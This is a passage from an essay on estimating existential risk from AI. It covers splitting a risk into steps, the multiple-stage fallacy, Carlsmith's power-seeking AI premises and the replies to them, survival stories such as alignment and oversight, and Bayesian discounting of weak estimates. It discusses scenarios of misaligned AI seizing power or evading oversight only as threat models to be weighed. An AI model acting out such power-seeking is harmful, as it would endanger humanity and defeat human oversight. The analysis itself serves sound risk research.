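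There are many ways to make such a split, and some are misleading. A 10 percent risk could be an even chance of 9.9 or 10.1 percent, an even chance of 1 or 19 percent, or a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent with a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent. The overall risk is the same in all three, but they suggest different things about what can be done. In the last, the risk depends almost entirely on which of the two worlds we are in. A programme can do little if that is already fixed, but it can do the most good if it can affect which world we are in, for example by persuading companies to keep a dangerous design off the market. A commenter on Froolow's essay recommended splitting only by things that the safety work cannot change, then asking what the work would achieve in each case. The survey answers do not show which sort of uncertainty the respondents had in mind, so the large share of low-risk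 products does not by itself make safety work less valuable.

A Bayesian network extends this approach to several causes. It is a diagram in which each uncertain claim is a node, with arrows from the claims that directly affect it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those claims being true or false. From these tables, one can calculate the probability of any outcome and update every node after learning that one of the claims is true.

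Networks take much less work than letting every claim depend on every other. A full description of six yes-or-no claims takes 63 probabilities. If a single two-valued cause explains all the dependence between them, 13 are enough, one for the cause and two for each claim. A plain chain takes only six, but they give only the probability that all six claims are true. In a network, every extra arrow into a node doubles the size of its table, and people have to supply numbers for combinations they have never thought about. They also have to decide where to draw the arrows, and leaving one out makes an assumption of independence that is easy to miss.

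The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, whose interactive version of Carlsmith's argument was discussed earlier, aimed to map how the main claims in the debate affect one another, building on a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow expected the project to replace his own figures. Later researchers tried to identify which claims belong in such a map by interviewing experts and building "conditional trees" of questions whose answers would change a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts. On average, the tree questions that would be settled in 2030 were about nine times as informative as AI questions from two forecasting platforms. With only eight forecasters, this result is preliminary, but it suggests that people can find claims on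 which much of the rest depends.

Comparing the product with a direct estimate of the whole risk is easy, provided the two figures are comparable. Froolow judged his respondents to be fairly consistent because their step averages multiplied to 18.7 percent and their direct estimates averaged 23.2 percent. But this comparison doesn't show whether each respondent was consistent. When each respondent's own answers are multiplied first, the geometric mean of odds of the products is 2.3 percent. The same kind of average of the same people's direct estimates is 23.2 percent, ten times as high. Skipped questions may explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it. Many respondents must have thought the whole risk was much higher than the product of their own step estimates, and only they could have said which of the two they would give up.

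## Does splitting a risk into many steps make the estimate too low?

Froolow's respondents put the whole risk at about ten times the product of their own step estimates. One possible explanation is the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's standard example is a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Even odds at each stage give Trump a 1.6 percent chance (0.5⁶) of the nomination, which he won in 2016.

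Events with a 1.6 percent chance do sometimes happen, so the example works only if the reasoning behind the estimate was bad. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Yudkowsky on three errors he sees in this kind of argument. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages went the surprising way. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so they treat every item on the list as necessary. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

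The failure to update can be surprisingly costly. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about Trump's chance of passing a stage except that it is the same at all six, and regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of passing the first stage is then 1/2. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of passing the next stage after k passes in a row is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the product is

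1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7,

or about 14 percent. That is nine times Silver's figure, although both calculations start from even odds. The stages of a real campaign differ from one another, so 14 percent is not a serious forecast either, but it shows how much difference updating can make even for someone with no inside knowledge.

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith warned of a separate problem. People might be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise would lower the total. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the right total is 30 percent and all the steps are equally likely.

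| Number of steps | Probability each step needs | Total if the estimator never goes above 80% | Total at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 82% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 94% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |

Capping the probability of each step at 80 percent has no effect on the estimate with three steps and little effect with six. With ten steps the estimate is about a third of what it should be, and with twenty it is far too low, even though 80 percent sounds like a fairly confident answer to each question.

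### Did this happen to Carlsmith?

Soares thinks splitting the risk into steps made Carlsmith's estimate too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6 percent for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5 percent for the three-premise version in the appendix. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of the two, 4.4 percent, and Soares worries that the format mostly determined the answer.

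Carlsmith's three-premise and six-premise versions both give a total of about 5 percent. If the number of premises had determined the total, the three-premise total would have been about eight times as high. The average probability he gives each premise (the geometric mean) is 61 percent with six premises and must be about 37 percent with three, as expected from a consistent estimator. But Carlsmith says he tried to make his probabilities agree across the versions, so he may have adjusted one set to fit the other, which weakens this evidence. The comparison also doesn't show that 5 percent is right.

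Soares also tried both versions on himself. His three numbers, 85, 95 and 95 percent, multiply to 77 percent. The six numbers he chose off the cuff for the longer version multiply to 69 percent. He attributed the difference to the fallacy and said that his real estimate was higher than either. Splitting the question further therefore lowered his result by about a tenth, even though he was on guard against this mistake. The drop could be much larger for people who are less alert to it or less confident about each step.

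### The chain rule is still a theorem

Multiplication is still valid. The chain rule gives the right answer for a hundred steps as well as for two, if every step is necessary and every probability is properly conditional on the earlier steps. When a product is too low, either some of the probabilities are too low or the outcome can happen without some of the steps. A critic who alleges a "multiple-stage fallacy" still has to identify which probabilities are too low or which steps are unnecessary.

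Carlsmith has also argued that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it assumes. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction requires several unlikely and nearly unrelated events, and anyone who judges it as a single story will miss most of the reason to doubt it. Many detailed technology forecasts have a milder form of the same weakness. Carlsmith thinks an argument should have as many steps as the claim does, and that no rule about the number of steps can replace judgment in choosing them.

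If one underlying fact would make several steps more likely, he would make that fact a premise. In the Trump example, the premise might be that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Suppose a forecaster gave that a 20 percent chance, and gave Trump a 70 percent chance of the nomination if it was true and 1 percent if it was not. The total would be about 15 percent, and readers could see how much it depended on the premise.

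It is less obvious what the underlying fact would be for AI. Carlsmith suggested very fast progress, general incompetence in how society responds, or that "Eliezer is right about stuff". He doubted that the difficulty of alignment was closely related to how soon powerful AI would arrive or how well institutions would respond. On that view, the main reason to raise the later probabilities if the early steps come true is that the people who predicted all of the steps deserve more trust. The case of Aida and Bjorn in the last section works the same way. Carlsmith therefore proposed a much shorter argument to set beside his own. It has two steps, estimating how likely advanced AI is by 2070 and then how likely it is that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows.

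He was less worried about leaving out routes to catastrophe that don't involve all six premises. Most of the stories he could think of involve all six, and he did not think the exceptions made up close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, leaving them out lowered his estimate by less than a factor of two. That would still matter to a funder, but it is too small to explain the difference between his 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent.

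### The 2.6 percent estimate

A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that everyone will literally die if developers build artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, with anything like present methods. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent. Harms replied in 2026, after checking with him what the steps in his estimate meant.

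The blogger listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe and estimated each on the supposition that the ones before it had failed.

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Running product of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to align it | 70% | 30% | 27% |
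| Researchers find better alignment methods, and developers use them | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| After a near miss, people shut the systems down and ban them | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog does not find 2.6 percent reassuring. He calls himself an optimist compared with others who have studied the subject, but he thinks the world should be doing far more to prevent a catastrophe. The figure covers only misaligned AI, and he adds about 8 percent for the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

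Small changes to the table have a large effect on the total. If the estimator is ten points less optimistic about each of the last four rows, the total rises to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 6.5 percent. If the estimator is ten points more optimistic, it falls to 0.8 percent. If the estimator is twenty points less optimistic, the total is 13.5 percent, about five times the original, even though the estimator still gives ordinary training an even chance of success.

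Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that the review avoids the most obvious mistakes, but he still finds all three of Yudkowsky's errors in it. He mainly criticizes its remark that, taking "the outside view on each step", one finds considerable uncertainty about many of them. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without relying on its details. But anyone estimating the fourth row has already supposed that companies built dangerous AI, that ordinary training failed to align it and that researchers failed to fix the problem, and there are no similar cases to consult about such a specific situation.

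He illustrates the point with an example in which splitting makes the estimate too high. Someone divides the next hundred years of living with superintelligence into single years and estimates the chance of surviving each one. They might say they know nothing about 2093 but that a 99 percent chance of surviving it sounds reasonable. Giving that answer for all hundred years implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. At 99.9 percent a year, which sounds about equally reasonable, the chance is under 10 percent.

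Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five rows leave out. People might use well-aligned AI for something terrible. One rogue system might hold everyone hostage with a biological weapon even if nearly all the others are aligned. Humanity might lose control gradually, without any attack, by competing with AI systems and depending on them. The rows also leave out routes that nobody has thought of.

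The blogger had anticipated this charge and replied that he had explicitly assumed the earlier failures when estimating each step, and that his steps were less closely linked than the stages of Trump's candidacy. A candidate who has survived three stages will probably survive the rest, but even if AI is misaligned and nobody has seen a near miss, it doesn't follow that the AI can defeat humanity.

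This seems a reasonable defence of the last row, since what a misaligned AI could do to us is partly a separate question from how it came to be misaligned. It is less convincing for the second and third rows, which both depend on how difficult alignment is. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case each of these safeguards fails 10 percent of the time, and a one-third chance that it is hard, in which case each fails 70 percent of the time. Each safeguard then has an overall failure rate of 30 percent, as in the table. But both fail 17 percent of the time, not the 9 percent we get by multiplying the two rates, because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard. This raises the total from 2.6 to 4.9 percent.

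If the blogger's 30 percent in the third row already takes this into account, it needs no correction. Only he could tell, and only by thinking about it carefully. Repeating a number after a failure that should have been discouraging isn't necessarily a mistake, but it needs an explanation.

Harms later conceded that he may have read the second row too narrowly. He took it to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers. Another reader pointed out that the blogger probably meant ordinary methods in general. If anything, the broader reading makes the third row harder to defend, because fewer methods are left to try once all the ordinary ones have failed.

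Harms suggests that, by Bentham's Bulldog's own standards, his estimate should be closer to that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from AI at about 10 percent. He does not ask him to become as pessimistic as the book. Giving even odds to each of the three middle rows would bring the total to 9 percent, which is a plausible size for the correction. But for the chance of catastrophe to reach 90 percent, the five failures would have to average about 98 percent each. No general warning about splitting claims into steps supports probabilities that high, so most of the gap between the blogger's estimate and the book's comes from a disagreement about AI.

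### Many routes to disaster

The opposite error is to list many routes to disaster and give each a moderate probability. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, where all six premises must hold, with a later one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe. A conjunctive outcome can be no more likely than its least likely step, and a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its likeliest route. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

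1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

If any of six independent routes could lead to disaster, and each has a 50 percent chance of doing so, the probability of disaster is 63/64, or 98.4 percent. That figure is as poor a reason to despair as the 1.6 percent estimate of Trump's chances was to dismiss him.

Any risk can be described in either way. If catastrophe needs all six of Carlsmith's premises, humanity survives if any of the six is false. Carlsmith's appendix includes a version phrased like this, which makes survival about 95 percent likely. Soares objects that it is no independent check, because it still needs six things to go wrong for a catastrophe, and moderate answers will still favour survival. (Carlsmith replied that he had meant it for a different bias. Some people think it a virtue to be sceptical of any claim, so it matters whether the claim is that we survive or that we don't.)

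Soares says a real test would list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which makes survival only 22.5 percent likely. These aren't Soares's own estimates. He uses them to show that the same habit of choosing moderate probabilities can produce a 5 percent risk or a 77.5 percent risk, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome that requires every step.

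Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. If humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the risk falls from 77.5 to 54 percent, and if that chance is 50 percent, the risk falls to 39 percent. Each list depends on the claim that its items are necessary, and people tend to check that claim more carefully when they dislike the conclusion.

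Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, an experienced forecaster, thought that its framing made readers too optimistic. Carlsmith's premises encourage a reader to picture one set of systems and ask whether it will seize power, but avoiding catastrophe requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that does. The reviewer wanted to ask what stable situation humanity could reach in which nobody would deploy a dangerous system, and how likely we are to reach it. The reviewer's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30 percent, and the reviewer guessed 35 to 40 percent for existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

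Carlsmith replied that a focus on good outcomes would bring in many issues his report did not set out to cover, such as people misusing aligned AI, or a mediocre future. But the point about the number of developers still holds. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5 percent chance of releasing a system that seizes power. If the chances are independent, the overall risk is 64 percent. If the developers all use the same methods, so that either all of them fail or none do, it is 5 percent. A reader who considers only one typical developer would estimate 5 percent in both cases, and one who adds up the 20 risks would estimate 100 percent.

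### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reverse Carlsmith's question by asking how humanity could survive the development of AI over the next few thousand years. They identify four main ways. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

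Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four conditional probabilities of failure. The philosophers count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. They work out the result for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
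|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's failure probabilities are 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance. A preprint of the paper gives the resulting risk as about 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

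Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach shifts the burden of proof. People naturally call accounts of how AI might destroy humanity speculative. But an optimist who is asked how humanity will survive also has to give an account, and it may be just as speculative. A worldwide ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years even though every country could gain by breaking it. This is a good reason to use the method, and it makes very low risk estimates harder to defend without argument.

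It is still open to the multiple-stage fallacy, though, because the risk is a product of several failures. The philosophers conclude that fairly conservative estimates give a risk of at least 5 percent, and cite the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent. With a fifth story, the moderate optimist's figure would be 3.1 percent, below their threshold. In a commentary on the paper, Leonard Dung points out such a story: humanity might survive because many powerful AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, keep one another in check, much as no single person has managed to end the world. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are happy to add it. Either the 5 percent then has to fall or the moderate optimist has to become less hopeful about the original four stories.

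The long period they consider also raises the opposite problem. They argue that oversight is unlikely to work because even small risks build up over thousands of years, unless the risks are perfectly correlated. This conclusion depends very heavily on the yearly risk. An independent risk of 1 in 1,000 each year makes destruction 86 percent likely within 2,000 years, while keeping the total below 10 percent requires a yearly risk of less than about 1 in 19,000. Few people could tell those two yearly risks apart by judgment. A society that had already lived safely with powerful AI for 500 years would also have good evidence that its yearly risk was low, so its risk estimates for later years should fall. Harms's warning about guessing a number for 2093 applies here too. In *What are the odds?*, another commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) also cautions about the philosophical limits of such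 "linear" models of risk.

Dung has a useful suggestion for combining the two methods. People who list survival stories may overlook some, so their estimate of the risk is an upper limit. People who list ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may overlook some of those, so theirs is a lower limit. Anyone who does both gets a range, and has made a mistake somewhere if the lower limit comes out above the upper one. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 5.1 percent by 2070 and also gave each of the four survival stories a 60 percent chance would fail this test. The survival stories would limit the risk to 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent, over thousands of years. (The test works only if both calculations mean the same thing by catastrophe.)

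Dung adds that a catch-all category does not remove the problem. An estimator can define the last survival story as "anything else", or define oversight broadly enough to cover every remaining case. But the estimate will still be wrong if the estimator did not have the neglected scenarios in mind when assigning that category a probability.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper limit but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend could have some other reason, but a sensible list will cover most cases. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has any experience of how civilisations survive superintelligence.

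The upper limit also depends on each safeguard guaranteeing survival when it works. In *AI Survival Stories* this is true by definition, because alignment counts as successful only if AI doesn't destroy humanity. It isn't true of the blogger's five rows, because ordinary training could align the great majority of systems and leave one dangerous exception, as Harms says. The 2.6 percent may therefore be too high, because it leaves out other ways of surviving, or too low, because the ones it includes might not be enough.

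### Does splitting help forecasters?

There is little firm evidence on whether splitting a risk into many steps makes people's estimates too low in practice. One essay that takes the multiple-stage fallacy seriously says its author has often seen people assert the bias but has not seen good evidence for it. The best-known psychological experiments are decades old and found biases in both directions.

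In a study published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people pairs of bets on drawing coloured marbles. In one pair, the first bet was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half were red. The second was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was only 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Another pair offered the same single draw or a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent were red. Most people preferred the single draw, although the seven tries had a 52 percent chance of winning.

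When people judge an outcome directly, they tend to overestimate its probability if it requires many steps and underestimate it if it could happen in several ways. If an argument requires every step to hold, multiplying the probabilities corrects the first mistake by lowering the estimate, so a lower number is not in itself a reason for suspicion. Harms agrees that people often forget to multiply the probabilities an argument depends on. One forecaster defended Carlsmith's method by saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic geopolitical events, and that going through the steps lowers their estimates.

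Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found a different effect in 1994. Students they asked for the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes gave an average answer of 58 percent. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and the averages added up to 73 percent. "Unpacking" a category into examples makes it seem more likely, probably because people think of more ways for it to happen. Listing ways AI could destroy humanity will therefore tend to raise estimates of the risk, and listing ways humanity could survive will tend to lower them, regardless of how plausible the items are. A conjunctive argument for catastrophe may also lower estimates, since readers see in each step another way for things to turn out well.

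In a 1994 paper, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether splitting helps people estimate unknown quantities. Participants either guessed a quantity directly or estimated several parts, which the researchers then multiplied. Splitting made the answers more accurate when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made them less accurate for more familiar quantities. This gives some support to splitting a question like the chance of an AI catastrophe, about which people are unsure. But unlike the factors used to estimate a quantity, probabilities can't exceed 1, so an extra step can lower the result but never raise it.

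None of these experiments asked people for conditional probabilities of unprecedented events decades away. The closest evidence, from AI risk estimates themselves, is mixed. Froolow's respondents fit Yudkowsky's description, but most of the superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises alone gave overall figures roughly equal to the product of their own probabilities for each step. They may have multiplied before answering, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about whether the steps influenced them.

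### Splitting B in the example programme

In the example programme, the estimator gave B, the probability that dangerous AI causes an existential catastrophe, a single value of 0.2. The next table shows the effect of deriving B from a list instead, with the other five factors unchanged.

| How the estimator gets B | B | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One direct judgment | 0.2 | 0.00003 |
| Three necessary steps at 0.5 each | 0.125 | 0.000019 |
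| Six necessary steps at 0.5 each | 0.016 | 0.0000023 |
| Four independent routes at 0.2 each | 0.59 | 0.000089 |

The highest result is 38 times the lowest, slightly more than the thirtyfold change from varying B across its whole 90 percent range. Yet most readers would find none of the numbers in the lists extreme. The three steps would have to average 0.58 to match the direct judgment of 0.2, the six steps would have to average 0.76, and the four routes would have to be about 0.05 each.

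An estimator who gets such different answers shouldn't simply average them. It is better to check whether catastrophe could happen without one of the six steps, and whether the later steps should still have a probability of 0.5 once the earlier ones have happened. The four routes should be checked for overlap, because an AI system that escapes control and one that seizes infrastructure may be the same accident counted twice.

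## How should weak evidence be discounted?

Someone who has checked every step of an estimate may still doubt the argument behind it. People often respond by multiplying the estimate by the chance that the argument is sound. If a catastrophe is 50 percent likely when the argument is sound, and the argument has a 5 percent chance of being sound, this gives 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent.

The shortcut treats the catastrophe as impossible if the argument fails. But a conclusion can be true even if an argument for it is bad, and the estimator presumably saw some risk before hearing the argument.

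### The missing term

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the full formula. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(sound) × P(X|sound) + P(unsound) × P(X|unsound).

If the estimator would put the risk at 2 percent without the argument, the total is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044, or 4.4 percent. The shortcut omits the second term, which makes up 43 percent of the total. The fallback probability, P(X|unsound), therefore deserves about as much thought as the argument. Raising it from 0.1 percent to 10 percent moves the total from 2.6 percent, which is close to the shortcut's 2.5 percent, to 12 percent, which is almost five times as high as the shortcut's result.

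Ord and his co-authors considered the opposite kind of argument, one concluding that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider. In their example, the reported risk is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

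A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. To make soundness easier to judge, Ord and colleagues divide it into the adequacy of the underlying theory, the adequacy of the model given that theory, and the correctness of the calculations. Mistakes have been found in all three. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, for instance, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

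They also note that the second term hardly matters when the argument already implies a moderate risk, since it might only change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. This holds if the argument is probably sound. But AI risk estimates often rely on arguments that the estimator thinks are probably wrong, and then the second term can dominate even when the argument implies a high risk.

Doubt about an argument moves an estimate toward the one you would hold if the argument failed, so it raises very low estimates and lowers high ones. For example, Thorstad's reported probability for Carlsmith's argument is 0.00002 percent. A reader who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 5 percent in that case, should estimate about 0.05 percent, which is 2,500 times higher. Thorstad may already have allowed for this. A second, independent argument for the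 same conclusion reduces the effect, because both would have to fail.

Multiplying a benefit by the probability of success is correct when failure brings no benefit. In the example programme, C is the 0.1 chance that the research applies, so multiplying by C is correct if inapplicable research does nothing. If such research still removed 0.1 percent of the risk, perhaps by training people who later do better work, the expected fraction removed would be 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029 instead of 0.002, making the programme's benefit 45 percent higher.

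### Shrinking toward a prior

A fixed discount also ignores how surprising the claim is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had seen people take estimates that looked too optimistic and multiply them by 1, 10 or 20 percent. Nothing ensured that the size of the cut reflected how weak the estimate was, how strong the person's earlier expectations were, or how far the estimate was from those expectations.

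He recommended treating the estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, a distribution for what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. People often do this informally, as when they judge that a restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars is probably not better than one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate addressed the same problem by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Applied to the two restaurants, that rule gives the first 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

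If the prior and the error in the estimate are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives a new mean that is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Cost-effectiveness can vary by orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to apply the rule to its logarithm.

Suppose someone estimates that a project is 1,000 times as cost-effective as a benchmark, with an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude (one standard deviation). The prior is centred on the benchmark and has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. In powers of ten, the estimate is 3 and the centre of the prior is 0. The weight on the estimate is

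(1/1.5²) / (1/1.5² + 1/0.5²) = 0.1,

so the new centre is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3, and 10^0.3 is about 2. The estimate of 1,000 times the benchmark has shrunk to a median of 2 times. A flat discount of 0.1 would have left it at 100 times. The number 0.1 appears in both calculations, but in the Bayesian one it multiplies the logarithm. Claiming a million times the benchmark instead of a thousand would raise the shrunken median only from 2 to 4, while the flat discount would leave 100,000.

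A funder needs the mean, which is 3.6 times the benchmark here. Both figures depend heavily on the prior and the error, as the table shows for the same estimate of 1,000.

| Spread of prior (orders of magnitude) | Error in estimate (orders of magnitude) | Weight on estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 8 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 32 | 620 |
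| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 32 | 44 |

With an error of 1.5, a flat discount of 0.1 gives the right mean only if the prior's spread is about 1.1 orders of magnitude. An estimator who picks a flat discount has also implicitly picked a prior, probably without examining it.

Karnofsky applied the same rule to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. If the prior for the value of paying has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim implies a value of X with an error as large as X, the shrunken value is X/(X² + 1). For a claim of a million, that is about a millionth. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure the claim is false, and instead multiplies the million by 0.0001, still gets 100 and pays. With shrinkage, larger threats count for less once X is above 1. This result depends on a normal prior on the ordinary scale,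 which makes very large values almost impossible, and on an error that grows in proportion to the claim.

In the comments, Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that estimates should move toward a prior, much as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. Karnofsky answered that *Probing the Improbable* used one of the methods he opposed. Ord replied that the paper was consistent with Bayesian probability but did not assume a normal or log-normal prior. He thought such a prior would be wrong both for the mugger and for the risks in his paper.

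The two-term formula suits an argument that either works or fails completely, while shrinkage suits a chain of rough guesses that are all somewhat off. An AI risk estimate can go wrong in both ways. Karnofsky himself thought people could rarely do the adjustment well with explicit numbers. He put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of reasoning, a preference he later developed into what he calls cluster thinking.

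### How sceptical should the prior be?

Steven Kaas gave the fullest reply in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). MIRI, which was raising money to work on AI risk, paid for the essay.

Kaas accepts the basic point and illustrates it with an imaginary charity that invents "metawidgets". Before any analysis, its work has a 49.99 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 50 percent chance of being worth 1, and a 0.01 percent chance of being worth 100. An analyst then reports that it is worth 100. This analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. Multiplying 100 by the analyst's 50 percent reliability gives 50. But the report is only four times as likely if the true value is 100 as otherwise, so the chance of 100 rises only to about 0.04 percent, and the expected value is 0.54.

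Kaas disputes how improbable very high values were to begin with. In one of Karnofsky's illustrations, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the centre of a normal prior, where the probability density is about 10²² times lower than at the centre. The prior in the 1,000-times example is less extreme, but it still gives a value that high only about a one-in-a-billion chance. Anyone who starts with such a prior has almost ruled out very high values before looking at the evidence.

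He quotes Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A normal prior would make such a gap nearly impossible. A log-normal prior makes it more plausible, although Shulman thought this prior was also hard to reconcile with the apparent possibility of preventing existential disasters.

As an alternative, Kaas considers a power law for the number of lives that a charity saves per million dollars. The minimum is 10, and the chance of saving at least X lives falls in proportion to X^−1.5. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The higher threshold is 100 times as large, but a charity is only a thousandth as likely to reach it, so charities above it contribute a tenth as much to the expected value as those above the lower one. Evidence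 that favoured the higher claim by a factor of ten would make the two contributions equal.

Kaas thinks such evidence is often available, because most of those million charities aren't attempting anything on that scale. He also notes that everyday evidence often outweighs much longer odds. The odds against a particular person abroad being someone you know may be billions to one, yet you soon become certain when you recognise a friend.

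Karnofsky granted that his model was a simplification, but said that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. He also believed that many past projects would have looked enormously valuable in a rough calculation, but that few had worked out. Kaas answered that if each such project had only a 10 percent chance of success, a few failures would be weak evidence against the estimates.

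Kaas seems to be right about the mathematics. Shrinkage turns an existential risk charity from a good idea into a bad one only if the prior nearly excludes very large effects, and personal experience is a poor basis for a prior that strong. This doesn't show that any particular estimate is correct. Kaas expects organisations to overestimate their own effectiveness, and shrinkage designed for random error does not remove a consistent bias.

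### GiveWell's adjustments for deworming

Deworming charities provide the best-documented set of evidence discounts, and an early case shows that a discount for waste gives almost no protection against very large errors in published figures. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can defended a deworming charity using a published cost of $3.4 per year of healthy life. About 74 percent of the charity's budget went directly to deworming programmes. He argued that even if the rest was wasted, the cost would rise only to $4.6, which was still excellent. In 2011 GiveWell found errors of about a hundredfold in deworming figures published by the World Health Organization, according to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming*.

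GiveWell's estimate relies mainly on a trial in Kenya that followed children for about 20 years after they were treated for worms. Averaged over three surveys, the treated group had incomes about 11 percent higher. For some years GiveWell divided the benefit by roughly ten because children elsewhere have fewer worms, and by another ten for what GiveWell (2017) calls "more subjective conservatism".

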